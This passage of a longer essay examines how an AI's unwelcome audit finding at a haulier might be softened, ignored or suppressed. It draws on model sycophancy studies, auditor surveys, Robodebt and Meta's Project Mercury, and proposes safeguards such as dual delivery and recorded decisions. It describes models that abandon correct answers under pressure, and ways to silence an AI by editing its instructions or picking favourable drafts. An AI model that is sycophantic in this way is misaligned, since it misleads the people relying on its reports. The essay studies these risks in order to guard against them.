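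Nobody seems to have tested a model against Argyris's own description of Model II. Pulipaka and colleagues came closest. They tried one prompt that told models to put accuracy first, and a second that kept the first prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure but also asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had disclosed. They scored coldness separately, in 110 other conversations, where a model failed if it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings or circumstances, or overrode their choices.

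| Model and fault | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | At most 1.8% |

The accuracy prompt removed most of the sycophancy but made the models colder. With the warmer prompt, they were still much less sycophantic than at the start and hardly ever cold. This somewhat supports the considerate version of the haulier's report, which combines a firm finding with courtesy. But Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the warmer prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The extra firmness of the accuracy prompt may be worth some coldness in a discrepancy report, where an abandoned finding could leave tired drivers on the road.

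*SWAY* (2026) found that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more sycophantic. The accuracy prompt may have worked better because it gave specific rules, such as drawing proportionate conclusions, instead of naming a fault to avoid. A company that writes its own prompt should test whether the prompt helps.

When Ma and colleagues trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, the models often became worse at correcting wrong ones. In a fact-checking test, training reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers after seeing evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on who presented the evidence. Training for both abilities at once reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The parts of the network that drove the two behaviours overlapped considerably,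 which may be why suppressing one tended to damage the other.

An AI trained like that would reject both the director's indignation and her tachograph records. Larger models may not have this problem. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, every model revised its position whenever new evidence called for it, even under the accuracy prompt. Prompting may do less damage than training, or the evidence in those conversations may have been too obvious to ignore. *Pressure, What Pressure?* proposes training with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence, so that a model can't score well just by refusing to change its position.

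None of these tests checks whether a model volunteers its evidence, says what would prove it wrong, and asks for a reply and takes it into account. To test for this Model II behaviour, researchers could plant some false patterns in logs like the haulier's. Each model would write a report, which trained raters could score with the advocacy-inquiry rubric. The model would then receive one of four replies: a polite acknowledgement, the missing records, an angry demand for withdrawal, or both the records and the demand. In the haulier's case, a model would pass if it withdrew the claim about penalties only when it received the records, and kept asking about the other 125 departures whichever reply it got.

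## What happens to unwelcome findings after delivery?

Even if a model passes such a test, its finding could still disappear once the company has it. On the third view, this usually happens to findings that threaten somebody's interests, however well the AI words them. Surveys of auditors, a public inquiry and a lawsuit give some idea of when people stop findings and whether better wording would have helped. A few organizations, however, have acted on findings that embarrassed them.

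### What auditors report

Like the haulier's AI, internal auditors compare practice with rules and report to the people in charge. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), nearly 55% said that somebody had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. 49% said they had been ordered not to audit high-risk areas, and nearly a third said they had been ordered to audit low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

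A larger survey from the same year found lower figures. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, reports that 23% of about 10,000 auditors worldwide had been told to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 11% preferred not to answer, and he suspects that some of them were intimidated. Among heads of audit the figure was 29%, still far below the 55% in the North American survey. That survey's figure may be higher because it was a quick survey about political pressure, and auditors who had experienced such pressure may have been more likely to respond.

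In both surveys, the auditors themselves judged whether their findings were valid or important. Their managers would probably describe some of the same episodes as correcting a mistake, and Rittenberg accepts that some pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts. Among auditors who had felt pressure, 31% named their own audit department as a source, and among junior staff 44% did. He suggests that some of these juniors had raised trivial points or written poor drafts. Cutting a muddled paragraph about a trivial point isn't suppression, and junior auditors might keep more findings in their reports if they wrote more clearly.

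Wording seems to have mattered less in most of the other cases. Of the 278 auditors who described what the pressure was about, at least 70% said the finding would have reflected badly on operational managers. Miller gives examples from interviews. One chief executive, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the head of audit to avoid direct knowledge of a problem. In another company, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present hers. The auditors' choice of words couldn't have helped much in either case, because the people who mattered had avoided the finding or already made up their minds.

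The 49% who had to stay out of high-risk areas made no findings there. In Accountants Daily's *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, an Australian auditor describes senior managers who wanted fewer audits each year because they disliked long lists of unresolved problems. The South African institute said in ITWeb's *Protect internal auditors now* (2025) that auditors were still reporting intimidation and pressure to conceal critical findings.

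Auditors who refuse to back down seldom lose their jobs immediately, and the more common punishments are ones a manager can easily deny. In Rittenberg's survey, a third said that they or their colleagues had been excluded from meetings afterwards, and 18% mentioned lost opportunities, but only 1% mentioned a pay cut.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. From 2015, a computer system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned $500 every fortnight. If she claimed benefits while out of work and truthfully reported no income, she had to prove she hadn't earned the $500, or pay money back. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General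 advised that aspects of this averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped relying on it and promised refunds.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had given much the same warning in 2014. A former director there told the public inquiry that the advice was "black and white" and as definitive as any he had seen, SBS reported.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the warning failed to stop the scheme, which the Department of Human Services had developed. Mark Withnell, a senior official there, told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

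In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's reply to his first request. When he asked again, the department told him the advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew this was misleading. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years afterward.

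The Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not think it had enough admissible evidence for a prosecution.

The 2014 advice eventually reached the Ombudsman with its wording intact but with a false explanation attached. The Royal Commission found that officials also held back the instructions the lawyers had worked from, which would have exposed the explanation as false. A discrepancy report therefore needs to include the question the AI was answering and the records it used. Otherwise, somebody at the haulier could tell the board that the 164 departures came from a trial of the new fatigue device, and the board would have no way to check.

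In 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services further unwelcome advice about the scheme. Nobody finalized it or gave it to the department's most senior official, who said she first learned of it in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly. In InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022), a department lawyer says this was ordinary practice. Outside advice arrived as a draft. The part of the department that had asked for it decided whether to have it finalized, so officials whose programme was at risk could shelve the advice without rebutting it.

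The consulting firm PwC's review of the scheme ended much the same way. In February 2017, Human Services hired PwC for about A$850,000 to examine how it checked benefit claims, under a contract that called for a final report. In April, PwC prepared slides for the minister's office, and a deputy secretary asked for many changes. Most were about presentation, but late one evening she asked PwC to add, if it agreed, that doing the checks online "was and still is the way to go". PwC agreed 13 minutes later. Before the end of the month, a PwC partner asked a colleague how far they were selling her message instead of presenting their own analysis.

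Officials also told PwC to call the report an "implementation strategy", so the partner began calling it the "non-report". By the end of May, PwC had finished a 106-page draft. It never delivered the report, and neither PwC nor the department has any written record of why. The department still paid the second half of the fee.

Better wording might have made a small difference here. One draft quoted an official complaining that the government cared only about the money, The New Daily (2023) reported, and no department would want that on file. But the summary of the finished draft was as tactful as the soft version of the haulier's report. It began by describing the policy's intent as "sound" and called for "a robust revision of the budgeted savings profile". Under questioning, the PwC partner put this more plainly, agreeing that there had been clear evidence the savings wouldn't materialize.

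PwC's contract didn't cover whether averaging produced accurate debts, so its report might not have stopped the scheme anyway. The officials may simply have been satisfied with the slides, as the Royal Commissioner suggested to the partner. There is no record of the decision, so nobody can rule that out.

In *When honesty seems impossible*, 25mojo uses Robodebt to illustrate Argyris's account of undiscussability. The account fits the lawyers quite well. They left advice in draft because that was how the department worked, and the Royal Commissioner called their approach "remarkably passive". It doesn't fit an official who knowingly misleads an investigator. Argyris's executives didn't notice the gap between what they said and what they did, whereas Wilson, according to the Commission, knew about it and hid it. Training in Model II might have helped the lawyers, but it is hard to see how any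 wording of the 2014 advice could have changed what she did.

### Meta's study of people who gave up Facebook

In 2020, Meta researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of the effects of giving up Facebook, code-named Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the result. This account comes from American school districts that are suing Meta and from internal documents they chose to cite.

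People inside Meta blamed the study's result on bad press about social media, although one employee privately insisted that the finding was valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon.

The objection is reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and say they do. But Meta could have tested this by asking a new group of participants beforehand what they expected. If only those who expected to feel better had improved, the company would have had good reason to reject the finding. Meta stopped instead, which left both the finding and its own objection untested.

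The dispute was about the method, and the documents cited in the lawsuit contain no complaint about how the researchers worded their result. The dispute ended after the first results, before anyone outside the company could join.

### Three cases in which findings survived

In a 2004 Harvard Business Review article, Michael Beer of Harvard Business School and the consultant Russell Eisenstat described a process they had designed for getting bad news to senior managers. The senior team writes down its strategy and appoints a task force of respected managers, who ask colleagues across the company what is getting in the way of that strategy. The task force then sits in the middle of a room and discusses what it heard while the senior team sits around it and listens. Afterwards the senior team draws up a plan, and the task force criticizes it.

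This protects the interviewees, who stay anonymous, and the task force members, who pass on what other people told them and so don't have to accuse the boss personally. The process takes weeks. Beer and Eisenstat report that businesses reorganized and performed better as a result, but they designed the process, ran it for clients and judged the results themselves.

*Knowledge for Action* (Argyris, 1993) describes a multi-year intervention in a consulting firm. Argyris interviewed the firm's top managers, watched them at work, organized his findings and discussed them with the managers. He then ran a seminar in which they practised on their own current problems. The book includes transcripts of managers discussing subjects they had previously avoided, and a chief executive hearing his subordinates review his performance.

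The transcripts are better evidence than a consultant's summary, because readers can disagree with Argyris about what they mean. However, he selected them, and he also advised the firm and developed the theory. Nobody independent seems to have checked whether the firm's managers would have learned to talk to each other anyway.

The fullest account of an unwelcome finding that was not set aside is *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* (Dixon-Woods, Campbell and colleagues, 2018), a study of Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American hospital and university group. After the group discovered serious misconduct by one of its physicians, its trustees wanted to know why employees hadn't spoken up. In 2014, a team from a British university interviewed 67 people, 20 of them senior leaders. Volunteers replied through a link that nobody at Johns Hopkins could monitor.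 They consented aloud so there would be no written record of who took part, and the hospital never saw the transcripts.

The interviewers found that leaders said they wanted to hear about risks to patients, but employees at every level were afraid to speak up or thought it pointless. Many talked about "untouchables", mostly senior physicians who shouted at people or broke safety rules and got away with it because they were powerful or brought in money.

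The leaders received the report in July 2014. They and the British team presented it to the board, to departments and at open meetings. Some employees then reported colleagues, and one said this was "to see if you are serious". Over the next two years, the leaders combined their scattered reporting channels, learned how to encourage people to speak up and practised difficult conversations in a two-hour workshop.

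A programme called Safe at Hopkins, which works outside the normal hierarchy, handled 382 reports of disruptive behaviour in those two years. It reviewed 55 of them in depth, and nine people eventually lost their positions of power.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues say that nobody has formally evaluated the programme. The British team did the interviews independently, but it learned what happened next from notes and accounts from the hospital's leaders, three of whom were co-authors. Some of the reporting channels existed before the interviews. The 382 reports could mean that people had become braver or that there was a great deal to report. The nine removals are more persuasive, because the organization had to give something up to make them.

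### What these findings had besides good wording

In all three cases, someone with power over the practice had asked for the finding. The people who gave information had some protection, and the people who received it had to respond. At Johns Hopkins, so many employees had heard the findings that the leaders could no longer drop them quietly.

Asking for a finding isn't enough, though. Human Services also asked for PwC's report, signed a contract that included it and paid for it. But the officials running the scheme supervised the review of their own work, and apparently nobody else was waiting for the report. At Johns Hopkins, by contrast, the trustees had authority over the managers whose conduct was in question, and outsiders had the evidence.

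Wording may have helped there as well. The findings described "untouchables" as a group and named nobody, so no surgeon had to defend himself when the report came out. Heads of department welcomed the programme because it gave them "cover and support" to deal with colleagues they had been reluctant to confront. Someone who holds the third view would say this proves their point, because the finding survived by serving the interests of people with the power to act on it. The earlier misconduct had also made it riskier to do nothing.

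These arrangements may also reflect willing leaders more than they cause good outcomes. A chief executive who lets a task force discuss his failings in front of him was probably ready to hear about them before it started. Consultants tend to publish the cases that went well, while suppressed findings come to light mainly when a court or commission investigates, so nobody knows how common either outcome is. The arrangements still seem worth copying, because most of them require few resources and several would have made the Robodebt findings harder to lose.

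### Why an AI's finding is easier to suppress

To suppress an auditor's finding, a manager usually has to ask a person to do something improper. The auditor will remember the request and may refuse, resign or tell the board. An AI's finding is easier to suppress. Someone at the haulier could remove the fatigue warnings from the folders the AI can read, or add a line to its instructions limiting it to fuel and delivery times. Either change would look like routine maintenance, and the AI would then produce an honest summary that doesn't mention tired drivers. In the two-stage illustration, this would reduce the burden of suppression from 60 to almost nothing.

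The company can't make a commercial model write whatever it likes. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the vendor sets limits in training, and that a company's prompts and workflows can move the model's answers only within them. Park measures such movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model picks one of two answers with probability p under a neutral prompt. To make the other answer equally likely, the prompt has to shift the probabilities by at least

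−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

This is 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. The more firmly training has fixed an answer, the harder it is for a company to reverse it.

Park tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on business decisions, and found that this kind of training made Meta's model much harder to steer, even when the company had a legitimate reason. Park considers this a problem for companies, but it gives unwelcome findings some protection, because it will be hard to prompt a model to deny what it has read in the log if its training strongly favours honesty.

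But the formula applies to a fixed situation, and the company decides what that is. It can avoid an unwelcome answer by withholding the log or never asking the question, so it doesn't need to reverse one. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can also retrain it, which removes even the vendor's limits.

Running the AI again is another easy way to remove an unwelcome finding. If the AI includes the finding in 90% of its drafts, a manager who asks for ten independent drafts has a 65% chance of getting at least one without it. At 99%, the chance is still almost 10%. She could circulate that draft and delete the others without telling the AI to leave anything out. She might not think of this as suppression if she was only looking for the draft that read best.

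A company may still need to change its AI or switch it off, to protect drivers' medical information or because the AI keeps miscounting. But the company can make such changes visible to someone other than the person who benefits from them.

### What to agree before the AI reports

The haulier could settle most of this on one page before the AI opens the log:

> The AI will compare the dispatch log with the rule "safety before schedule". It will send its first complete note to the operations director and Ms Shaw at the same time, and to the board's safety committee on 1 May with any replies. Only the committee may narrow the comparison, and the note will list anything left out. By 31 May the director will accept the finding, correct it or reject it with reasons. Ms Shaw will keep the original note, every later version, the replies and the decision for five years. She will also record any change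 to the AI's instructions or access, who made it and why. The director may pause the AI at any time, and Ms Shaw will record the pause in the same way.

Sending the first complete note to two people deals with the ten drafts, because Ms Shaw will already have that note when the director asks for another version. It also helps that the committee expects something on 1 May, because its members can ask why if nothing arrives, which nobody did about PwC's report.

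Reporting to a committee does not guarantee that auditors will be free from pressure. Miller recommends that they report directly to the board and have a written charter that gives them unrestricted scope. Yet among the heads of audit who had come under pressure, 12% said that some of it came from the board and 6% said that some came from its audit committee. The haulier's committee should at least include someone who had no part in agreeing to the penalty clauses.

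The rule about scope exists because a finding is easiest to stop before it is made. There are good reasons to narrow some comparisons. If the committee excludes medical records, the note can include a sentence about it, and readers will know that the AI can't tell whether a driver was ill. If the committee excludes every contract with a late penalty, readers will see that too, and some will wonder why.

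The deadline comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which recommended that departments have three months either to finalize draft legal advice or to document their decision not to, with reasons. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needed new legislation accompany every version sent to other agencies or ministers, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with departments under investigation. Under these rules, an official could still have rejected the lawyers' warning in 2014, but she would have had to record her reasons under her own name.

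A written reason also helps readers tell rejection from suppression. The director may be right to reject a finding, for instance if the fatigue device gives a false alarm every other morning. If she writes that down, anyone can check it against the device's records. If she writes only that the note is "unhelpful", a later director can see from the file that nobody refuted the finding, and can reconsider it without starting over. If Meta had recorded its objection and the test that would settle it, a later team could have run that test.

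Protecting sources is harder for an AI than it was for the interviewers at Johns Hopkins. They could promise anonymity because people chose to talk to them, whereas the haulier's dispatchers never agreed to be sources. Leaving out names doesn't help much, because if the list includes a 06:00 departure from a small depot, everyone there knows who was on duty. The director and the dispatchers still need the list, but the company can keep it from other readers. Ms Shaw can also pass on the substance of private replies without saying who sent them.

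Legal exposure involves a similar compromise. At Johns Hopkins, a committee of senior leaders gathers information about disruptive physicians from several sources, and its work is protected from disclosure in lawsuits. The haulier could ask its lawyers whether it can get similar protection, which would give the directors less reason to stop the AI from looking. But it would also make it safer for them to read the finding and do nothing. If the company uses this protection, the committee should include at least one member from outside management who will ask what happened to each finding.

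The company also has to reply to the people who helped. At Johns Hopkins, employees had stopped raising concerns more because nothing happened than because of angry responses. If dispatchers spend an afternoon explaining what they did after the warnings and never hear the result, they will have little reason to answer the AI's next question. A two-line message from Ms Shaw in June would be enough.

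If the company rejects the finding, the AI should keep to the channels it has, as the laboratories' rules require. It can check that the company's reason is on file and point out, once, any figure in it that the log contradicts. It should then drop the matter unless new records arrive. If the committee asks the following year whether lorries have left on schedule after fatigue warnings, the AI should give the figures and say that the director rejected the earlier finding and why.
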